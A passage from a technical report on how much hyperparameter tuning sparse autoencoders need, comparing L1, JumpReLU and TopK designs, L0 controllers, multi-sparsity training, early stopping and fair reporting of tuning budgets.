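| 1.1 times | 3,000 | 303,000 |
| 1.01 times | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

In the first row, each step multiplies λ by 1.0003, so λ doubles in about 2,300 steps (ln 2 / ln 1.0003). The benchmark's runs use 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 195,000 steps, so doubling λ takes little more than 1% of a run. With the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues mostly used, the same data would last only about 1,500 steps, and the controller could raise λ by less than 60% over the whole run.

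A gain higher than 0.0003 would help, but only up to a point. Multiplying it by 128, to match the larger batches, would double λ in about 18 steps. The smoothed L0 reflects roughly the last 100 batches, so λ would have doubled several times before the controller could measure the effect. The gain and the smoothing therefore need tuning too, and their best values depend on the batch size and the length of the run.

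In runs of a suitable length, the controller gives L1 and JumpReLU SAEs much of the direct control over L0 that TopK has. For Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU penalties that Bussmann and colleagues found for L0 values of 64 and 16 differed by a factor of 20. At full gain, the controller could cover that range in about 10,000 steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same constants for L1 and JumpReLU and report precisely matched L0 values, so they didn't need to interpolate between runs. Their L1 SAEs kept the warm-up, and the controller took over after the first third of training, while their JumpReLU SAEs started at full penalty.

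The controller may work less well on language models, where some users of the original JumpReLU recipe found that L0 barely fell for the first billion tokens. If L0 didn't respond at all, m would reach its limit of 100 after about 15,000 steps, or 63 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. L0 could then drop far below the target once the thresholds caught up. The reduced gain protects against this only if L0 is already falling. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also used adaptive control of an L1 penalty, but in a toy model with 20 latents and a known true L0 of 1.23.

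### Putting the target into the penalty

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a simpler approach for JumpReLU, with the target in the loss itself:

penalty = λ × (L0 / target − 1)²

The usual JumpReLU penalty charges λ for every active latent. Here, the charge for one more active latent is about

2λ × (L0 / target − 1) / target.

With λ = 1 and a target L0 of 50, the penalty for each additional active latent is 0.04 at an L0 of 100, 0.008 at 60 and zero at 50. Below the target it becomes negative, which favours more active latents. The penalty therefore adjusts automatically, without a gain or smoothing.

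L0 should settle slightly above the target, because the marginal penalty is zero at the target and extra latents still improve the reconstruction. Suppose the target is 50 and it takes a marginal penalty of 0.001 to keep L0 from rising. The formula gives that penalty at an L0 of 51.25 with λ = 1, but at 62.5 with λ = 0.1. A researcher still has to choose a large enough λ, though one value can serve several targets. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used λ = 1 for all their targets, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar to that of the ordinary penalty.

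As written, the formula applies to each token separately. If the target is 50 active latents, two tokens with 25 and 75 meet it on average, but each incurs a penalty of 0.25λ. This discourages the SAE from using more latents on complicated tokens. Being able to do so is one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK. Applying the penalty to the average number of active latents over a batch would avoid the problem.

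*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives an example of this kind of penalty missing its target. A variational SAE adds random noise to the encoder's values before it selects the active latents. Baker and Li trained these SAEs with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model, with a target L0 of 256 for JumpReLU and k = 256 for TopK.

| Starting noise | JumpReLU L0 | JumpReLU explained variance | TopK explained variance |
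|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 122 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.37 | 203 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 0.22 | 331 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.14 | 268 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| None | 270 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

With the most noise, L0 fell to 122 and 203. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed values below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At a noise level of 0.22, L0 instead overshot by about 30%. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, since they trained 13 seeds at each of these noise levels and L0 varied by no more than about 6 between seeds.

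The last row is the best guide for most users because ordinary SAEs don't add this noise. L0 in that row was about 5% above the target, and the formula also predicts an overshoot. TopK kept L0 at 256 throughout, but an exact L0 doesn't guarantee a good SAE. TopK's reconstructions were worse at every noise level, and at a noise of 0.22, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped little more than random sets would.

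### Searching for L0 during training

The controller and the target penalty both require the researcher to know which L0 to aim for. *Sparse but Wrong* describes an attempt to find it automatically by following the decoder similarity c_dec towards its minimum. The procedure changes L0 slightly, trains for 100 steps, averages c_dec over the last 10 of them and estimates a slope:

slope = change in c_dec / change in L0

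If L0 falls from 300 to 298 and c_dec falls from 0.0200 to 0.0198, the slope of c_dec against L0 is 0.0001. A positive slope means a lower L0 reduces c_dec, so the optimiser lowers L0 again. Once c_dec starts to rise as L0 falls, the slope turns negative and the optimiser raises L0.

Since c_dec is nearly flat just above the best L0, noise could stop the search too soon. The researchers therefore shift the slope by 10% of its size to favour lower values. (Their printed formula subtracts this amount, which would favour higher values in an ordinary minimiser, so the sign is probably a slip.)

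A change in L0 also takes many steps to show up in c_dec, so the search can easily go past the best value. Since an SAE may never recover from too low an L0, the search has to start high and move slowly, changing L0 by at most 1 to 5 latents per measurement. At 1 latent per 100 steps, going from 500 to 200 takes 30,000 steps, about a quarter of a run of 500 million tokens in batches of 4,096. Measuring c_dec would add only about 4% to the compute for an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

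The method worked very well in toy models but needed "a lot of hyperparameter tuning" on language models. The starting L0, the 10% shift, the optimiser's learning rate and the limits on each change all strongly affected the search.

That tuning could easily take more compute than the sweep it replaces. In the earlier example, testing 25 values of k with one seed each and shared activations took 8.5 times as much compute as a single run. Nine trial runs of the automatic search, each with fresh activations, would take more than that. The method would save compute only if settings tuned at one layer also worked at many others, which the paper doesn't test.

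### One SAE for several levels of sparsity

A TopK SAE does badly when a researcher raises k well above its training value. The Multi-TopK loss of Gao and colleagues addresses this by training at two values of k at once:

loss = L(k) + L(4k) / 8

L(k) is the reconstruction loss using the k largest latent values. In the running example, a third active latent raised the error from 0.01 to 0.05. If the second term used three latents, it would push the third latent's value towards zero, which would bring the error back to 0.01.

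With this loss, the reconstruction kept improving as k rose through all the values Gao and colleagues tested. A fixed threshold also worked almost as well as TopK, and it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The result at the original k was slightly worse, but they do not say by how much in the text.

Later work found no such loss. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* trained one SAE, called HierarchicalTopK, for a range of k up to 128 and compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at k = 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE reconstructed activations at least as well as the separate ones at every L0 up to 128.

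In text retrieval, *SPARSEUP* (2026) trains models that represent queries and documents as sparse vectors. Models trained at one fixed k likewise did worse when they kept more entries. Training at several sparsity levels at once helped most at the sparsest levels, and it lowered search quality by at most 0.4 points when the model kept every entry.

Based on the earlier figures for Gemma-2-2B, training one SAE instead of three that share activations would save about 27% of the compute at a width of 16,384 latents and 65% at 1,048,576. The extra loss terms would offset some of this saving.

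A similar idea works for width. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested SAEs, in which each narrower SAE consists of the first latents of the wider one. They share the encoder's computation, so a training step takes only about 1.25 times as long as one for the widest SAE alone. Google DeepMind used nested widths in *Gemma Scope 2*, but still trained separate SAEs for different levels of sparsity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists the target L0 ranges for these SAEs as roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150.

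Good reconstruction at every k doesn't show that the latents are right. If k has a correct value, the loss at a lower k rewards latents that mix features, and this affects every level because they all share the same latents. In the toy model from *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the SAE recovered the true features only when the higher k had far more weight than the lower one. Multi-TopK gives the higher k only an eighth of the weight, so it could produce mixed latents despite good reconstruction if the lower k is below the true L0.

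### Tuning on small SAEs

Testing settings on small SAEs works if a rule connects the best small-scale value to the best large-scale one. Gao and colleagues had such a rule for the learning rate, which should fall as 1/√n. They also fitted a formula for the error of SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. For 131,072 latents and k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42. Doubling k lowers the error to 0.37, and using eight times as many latents instead lowers it to 0.36. A researcher could use such a formula to compare the two options without training either SAE. This one holds only while k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, and it would have to be refitted for other language models.

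The rule for training length has limits too. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew more slowly than the number of latents, so wider SAEs had fewer tokens per latent. For an SAE 128 times as wide, tokens per latent would fall by a factor of about 5.5. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, since each latent would eventually get almost no training signal.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the same kind of rule to the length of their synthetic vectors. When they changed the length from the usual 768 entries, they scaled the number of samples by (length/768)^0.6, which gives about 303 million samples for 1,536 entries. Gao and colleagues had fitted this exponent to the number of latents. Applying it to vector length is plausible because longer vectors also add parameters, but it is an assumption.

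### Do settings transfer between models?

Reusing hyperparameters that someone else has already tuned saves the most compute. The main example is the JumpReLU defaults of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Their published comparisons cover only Gemma 2 9B, but they report very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models.

*Sparse but Wrong* reused most of Anthropic's JumpReLU settings on Gemma-2-2B, including the bandwidth of 2, but raised the penalty over only the first 100 million tokens instead of the whole run. Settings have also failed to transfer in some cases, as with Bussmann and colleagues' penalties for GPT-2 small and Gemma, and with Simon and colleagues' TopK SAEs on some protein and image models.

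Details that papers rarely list as hyperparameters can matter as well. Baker and Li compared two implementations of the same objective, a TopK SAE with an added penalty on squared activations. The results differed until they matched five details:

- whether the penalty had a warm-up
- how the SAE used its biases
- the initial length of the decoder's directions
- the random distribution of the initial weights
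- whether training removed the part of each gradient that would only change a direction's length

With the first three matched, explained variance was still 0.828 in one implementation and 0.846 in the other. Matching the gradient step closed most of that gap, which is small but large enough to affect a close comparison between designs. The same step had no detectable effect in a TopK SAE without the penalty, so whether a detail matters can depend on the design. Someone who copies only the listed settings into another library may get different results.

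### Stopping bad runs early

A researcher can also start many runs and stop the least promising ones early. Suppose all 25 runs in the search over k start together, and the researcher stops 20 of them after a fifth of the tokens. Training the SAEs then takes as much compute as 9 full runs. With shared activations, the whole search takes about 3.5 times as much compute as one run, compared with 8.5 times without early stopping.

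The saving is real only if early results predict final ones, and several findings suggest that they often don't:

- **Learning rate.** Choosing the leader after a short run would tend to favour a rate that is too high for a long one, since Gao and colleagues found that training to convergence needs a lower rate.
- **Number of active latents.** An early check would count unfairly against SAEs with a low k, which can take longer to revive their dead latents.
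- **Penalty weight.** In Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, the penalty rises until the end of training, so the final L0 isn't known before then. The shorter warm-up in *Sparse but Wrong* should make an earlier check more informative, since the penalty stays constant for most of the run.

Some failures are clear enough to act on at once, such as a loss that has become an invalid number, or a controller that has held m at 0.01 or 100 for thousands of steps while L0 stays far from the target. In the second case, restarting with a new initial λ is probably a better use of compute than finishing the run.

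The table lists the settings or runs that each method removes and the choices it adds.

| Method | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 controller | Search for the λ that gives a chosen L0 | Target L0, gain, reduced gain, two smoothing factors, tanh scale, limits on m |
| Target-L0 penalty | Search for the λ that gives a chosen L0 | Target L0, one weight that must be large enough |
| Search by decoder similarity | Choice of k | Starting L0, slope shift, learning rate for L0, limits on each change, measuring interval, averaging window |
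| Multi-TopK | Separate runs for higher values of k | Second value of k, its weight |
| HierarchicalTopK | Separate runs for each k up to a maximum | Maximum k |
| Nested widths | Separate runs for each width | List of widths, weight of each |
| Tuning on small SAEs | Trial runs at full size | Sizes of the small SAEs, a scaling rule for each setting |
| Copying published settings | Most of the search | Rescaling of activations, a check that the implementations match |
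| Early stopping | The rest of each rejected run | Time of the check, measure to rank by, number of runs to keep |

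## Would counting the sweeps change which method looks cheapest?

Comparisons of SAE designs usually show each design's best runs but not how many runs it took to find them. The best of twenty runs usually beats the best of two, so uneven tuning can make the worse design look better. The extra runs also use compute that a plot of the best runs leaves out.

### The expected best of n runs

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected score of the best run as a function of the number of runs, n. Suppose a researcher picks settings at random, and let V be the score of one run. The best of n runs is at most v only if all n runs score at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. This gives

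expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The researcher can estimate these probabilities from runs that already exist, so the curve takes no further training.

Take two invented SAE designs, scored by explained variance at the same L0. Design A is tolerant: half of its settings give 0.70 and the other half 0.74. Design B is fussy: one setting in ten gives 0.80 and the rest give 0.50. The formula becomes

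A: 0.74 − 0.04 × 0.5ⁿ

B: 0.80 − 0.30 × 0.9ⁿ

| Runs for each design | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.557 |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.695 |
| 16 | 0.740 | 0.744 |
| 20 | 0.740 | 0.764 |

After 2 runs each, A is far ahead, but after 20 runs each, B leads by 0.024. A paper that gave B 20 runs and A only 2 would report a lead of 0.034 for B, while one that did the reverse would put A ahead by 0.183. B can reach a higher score, but a user can expect it to overtake A only after about 16 runs, so A is the better choice for someone limited to five.

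The same reversal occurs with real models. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a small neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. The network's best accuracy was higher (40.5% against 39.8%), but with fewer than about ten trials, logistic regression was expected to do better. Each logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while each network trial took 39 seconds on a graphics card. Ten trials of the network therefore take about as long as 250 of logistic regression, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the budget were set in hours instead of trials.

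The method can also estimate how much tuning went into an old result. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected best score matched the published one after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one GPU. The BiDAF paper had not reported how its developers tuned the model.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because it is calculated as if a search could draw the same run twice. This matters most when n is close to the number of runs available. The paper also derives an unbiased version.

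### Speed-ups that shrank after tuning

Researchers have studied uneven tuning more closely in language-model training. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments to the model's weights. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by tuning eleven optimisers separately. On smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They then fitted rules for how the important settings change with scale and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other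 optimiser needs. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speed-up was only about 1.1 times.

Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast in a recipe that several of the earlier papers had copied. Using the same settings for every optimiser does not fix this, because the best settings differ between optimisers. Lion, which is closely related to AdamW, worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. The paper that introduced the optimiser Soap was one of the few to tune its baseline independently, and its claimed speed-up was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

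Poor tuning can hurt the new method too. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with model size for three of the newer optimisers. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared. They also point out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute, so a small tuning error can create or hide a large speed-up. The two papers still report different gains at around a billion parameters, despite careful tuning in both.

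Neither speed-up includes the hyperparameter search. An optimiser that is 1.1 times as fast saves 9% of a run, so one extra tuning run at full size would use up the savings from ten final runs. If the optimiser were 1.4 times as fast, the extra run would use up the savings from two and a half final runs. A new optimiser is therefore worth adopting for a single large run only if its settings can be found on small models.

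### Uneven tuning in SAE comparisons

Some SAE comparisons gave the baseline an advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained all their Gated SAEs with a learning rate of 0.0003, which they had chosen by sweeping the L1 baseline on a one-layer model. This favours L1 on that model, so the Gated SAE's better results are more convincing than they would be after equal tuning. On two larger models, they tried baseline learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00075, saw no noticeable difference and tried no others. The baselines also had 50% more latents at most sites (196,608 against 131,072), which also favours L1.

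The comparisons by Gao and colleagues are harder to judge. On GPT-2, their baselines were tuned over large grids and generally had no more dead latents than TopK, so they were probably tuned reasonably well. At a width of 32,768, TopK had a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier than the ReLU and ProLU designs but was comparable to the Gated SAE. The Gated SAE had the smallest grid, with 15 combinations against 40 and 36 for the other two baselines, so more tuning might have put it ahead.

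Gao and colleagues say they are less confident in their comparison runs on GPT-4 than in those on GPT-2, although the results agree. They used similar hyperparameter grids for both models, and the best values for GPT-4 may lie outside those grids. If so, the comparison would favour TopK, the design whose training they had studied in most detail.

*Llama Scope* compared TopK with L1 while holding all other hyperparameters constant. TopK lowered L0 from about 150 to 50 and reconstructed the activations at least as well. Shared settings favour whichever method they suit, as the example of Lion shows, but a threefold difference in L0 is probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

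Limited compute makes these problems worse. One researcher, who lacked the resources for a large sweep, tested several alternatives to the L1 penalty on a small model trained on Othello games. For each alternative, the researcher guessed some settings, typically trained 8 to 16 SAEs, and then trained more near the promising settings. The researcher trained the L1 baseline once, with a λ from someone else's earlier sweep. The score was the number of facts about the board that single latents could detect reliably. L1 scored 29, TopK scored 34, and a variant called leaky TopK scored 45.

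The uneven number of attempts favours the alternatives. The earlier sweep had also produced an L1 SAE that scored 33, which nearly closes the gap with plain TopK. But such a small search may have missed the best settings for the alternatives. The researcher did not consider the results strong evidence against L1.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* has the most uneven grids. It proposes the AEN-SAE, which gives each latent its own L1 weight and adds a penalty on squared activations. The printed grid has 144 combinations for the AEN-SAE, although some values appear twice, compared with 6 for TopK and 5 for L1. The paper also trained TopK without the auxiliary loss and the parallel starting directions that normally prevent dead latents. It left out the auxiliary loss to equalise compute and isolate the effect of the new design.

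All of this favours the AEN-SAE, especially on dead latents. On Pythia 70M at an L0 of about 32, 1.3% of its latents were dead, compared with 13.9% for TopK, but TopK might have had far fewer if trained with a normal recipe. TopK still explained more of the variance (0.760 against 0.719), and this result is more trustworthy because the tuning favoured the AEN-SAE.

### Counting runs for three kinds of user

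Whether TopK saves runs depends on what the user wants. The table counts runs for one layer and one width, under these assumptions:

- Every design needs a choice between four learning rates.
- Hitting a known L0 with a penalty takes five values of λ.
- Finding an unknown best L0 means comparing ten levels of sparsity.
- Published values work for everything else, including JumpReLU's bandwidth, the auxiliary loss and the controller that adjusts λ during training.
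- No run fails, and nobody repeats runs with new seeds.

The lower number in each range is for a user who tunes the learning rate at one level of sparsity and keeps it for the others, and the higher number is for a user who tries every combination.

| What the user wants | L1 | L1 with controller | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE at a known L0 | 8 to 20 | 4 | 8 to 20 | 4 |
| SAEs at six levels of sparsity | 9 to 24 | 9 to 24 | 9 to 24 | 9 to 24 |
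| One SAE at an unknown best L0 | 13 to 40 | 13 to 40 | 13 to 40 | 13 to 40 |

For training one SAE at a known L0, TopK needs 50 to 80% fewer runs than L1 or JumpReLU. The higher figure may be more realistic, because changing the learning rate can also change L0, so a user who tunes λ first may have to tune it again. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) swept both the learning rate and λ for every setting it studied.

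If the runs share activations, cutting their number reduces compute by a smaller proportion. For the SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, 20 runs take 2.9 times as much compute as 4, or about $2.80 against $1 at Karvonen's price. With 1,048,576 latents, 20 runs take 4.9 times as much compute as 4. TopK therefore saves only a few dollars on a small SAE, but the saving could determine whether a group can afford to train a very wide one.

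A controller avoids the same runs as TopK does if its published constants work. If the user has to try three values of its gain, the number of runs rises from 4 to 6, which is still fewer than for ordinary L1.

If a user wants SAEs at six levels of sparsity and any well-spaced levels will do, TopK saves nothing, because each value of λ tried with L1 or JumpReLU produces a usable SAE. If the levels have to be exact, L1 or JumpReLU might need one correction run per level. The total is then 15 to 30 runs, and TopK saves 20 to 40%.

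Published run counts can be a misleading measure of how hard a method is to tune. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six L1 penalties at each width but only two values of k, 80 and 160, for BatchTopK. BatchTopK needed a third as many runs because the study covered fewer sparsity levels with it.

**When the best L0 is unknown**, TopK again doesn't shrink the sweep, because a user has to compare SAEs at different levels of sparsity with any design. *AudioSAE* (2026) chose BatchTopK for models that process sound, partly for its control over sparsity. It still tested ten SAEs for every layer, covering five values of k from 25 to 200 at two widths, before settling on k = 50 and the narrower width.

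This user also has to evaluate every candidate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sparse probing took 20 to 40 minutes per SAE on an H100. At that rate, testing 13 SAEs would take four to nine hours for any design, so the choice of design affects the total even less.

The run counts for JumpReLU are the least certain. Trying three bandwidths would add two runs to each lower number and triple each higher one. The length of each run matters more. If the original recipe needs 2 billion tokens per run, eight runs take 16 billion, which is 20 times as many as four TopK runs of 200 million. For six levels, the two methods need the same number of runs, but JumpReLU would use ten times as many tokens.

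### How a large suite spreads the cost

The 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* cover 32 layers, four positions within each layer and two widths. *Llama Scope* used the same learning rate and k of 50 for all of them, and rescaled the activations at each position so that these settings would carry over.

If a group keeps N SAEs and discards m others of the same size, the number of runs per SAE it keeps is

(N + m) / N = 1 + m/N

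The table applies this to the search for one SAE at a known L0 and assumes that a single search serves the whole suite. The numbers of discarded runs are also assumptions and do not come from He and colleagues.

| Search | Discarded runs | Runs per SAE, group keeping 1 | Runs per SAE, group keeping 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, four learning rates | 3 | 4 | 1.01 |
| L1, four learning rates and five values of λ | 19 | 20 | 1.07 |

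Choosing TopK cuts the number of runs by 80% for a group that trains one SAE, because the group would otherwise run a whole search for a single SAE. For a group that trains 256 SAEs, the saving is only about 6%, so it has much less reason to care how hard a design is to tune.

However, this holds for L1 only if the whole suite can share one search for λ, as it can for the learning rate. The same λ can give very different values of L0 at different sites, even after rescaling. If each site needed its own five values of λ to reach an L0 of 50, the L1 suite would take 1,295 runs (20 for the first SAE and 5 for each of the other 255), while TopK would take 259.

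People who download the SAEs don't need to run the search themselves. He et al. released the suite partly to spare others from repeating the training, and they also tested it on longer texts. On texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as those used in training, reconstruction error near the end was 12% higher and L0 rose from 50 to 55. But anyone who needs a very different L0 has to train new SAEs. A poor choice of L0 also affects every SAE in the suite. If the best L0 for these layers is closer to 200, as *Sparse but Wrong* found for one layer of a smaller Llama model, then L0 is too low in all 256.

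### What a paper would need to report

*Show Your Work* includes a checklist of what papers should report when they tune hyperparameters: the range of each setting, the number of trials, the method of choosing values, the criterion for selecting the best configuration, and the average running time. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, none reported every item. Although 74% gave at least some of the best-performing settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

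To check a claim that one SAE design is cheaper than another, a reader would also need some details specific to SAEs:

- the number of runs for each design, including baselines and discarded runs, with the width and token count of each
- the L0 that each run reached, and the L0 the researchers wanted
- the number of failed runs, and how far each got before it stopped
- whether runs shared activations
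- the compute used for evaluation

A total for the whole project, like the one in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, can't show whether one design needed more exploratory runs than another.

The simplest solution is to publish the logs of every run, as Wen and colleagues did for their optimisers. A reader could then calculate the expected best score of each design after 2, 5 or 20 runs. The formula for this assumes that the researchers drew settings at random, so it doesn't strictly apply to grids or to settings chosen by hand. Drawing λ and the learning rate at random would take no more compute than a grid of the same size.

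Dodge and colleagues point out that a comparison can be unfair even when each method gets the same number of trials, because people who know a method well can search a narrower and better range. Researchers should therefore state where their ranges came from and which values they copied from earlier work.
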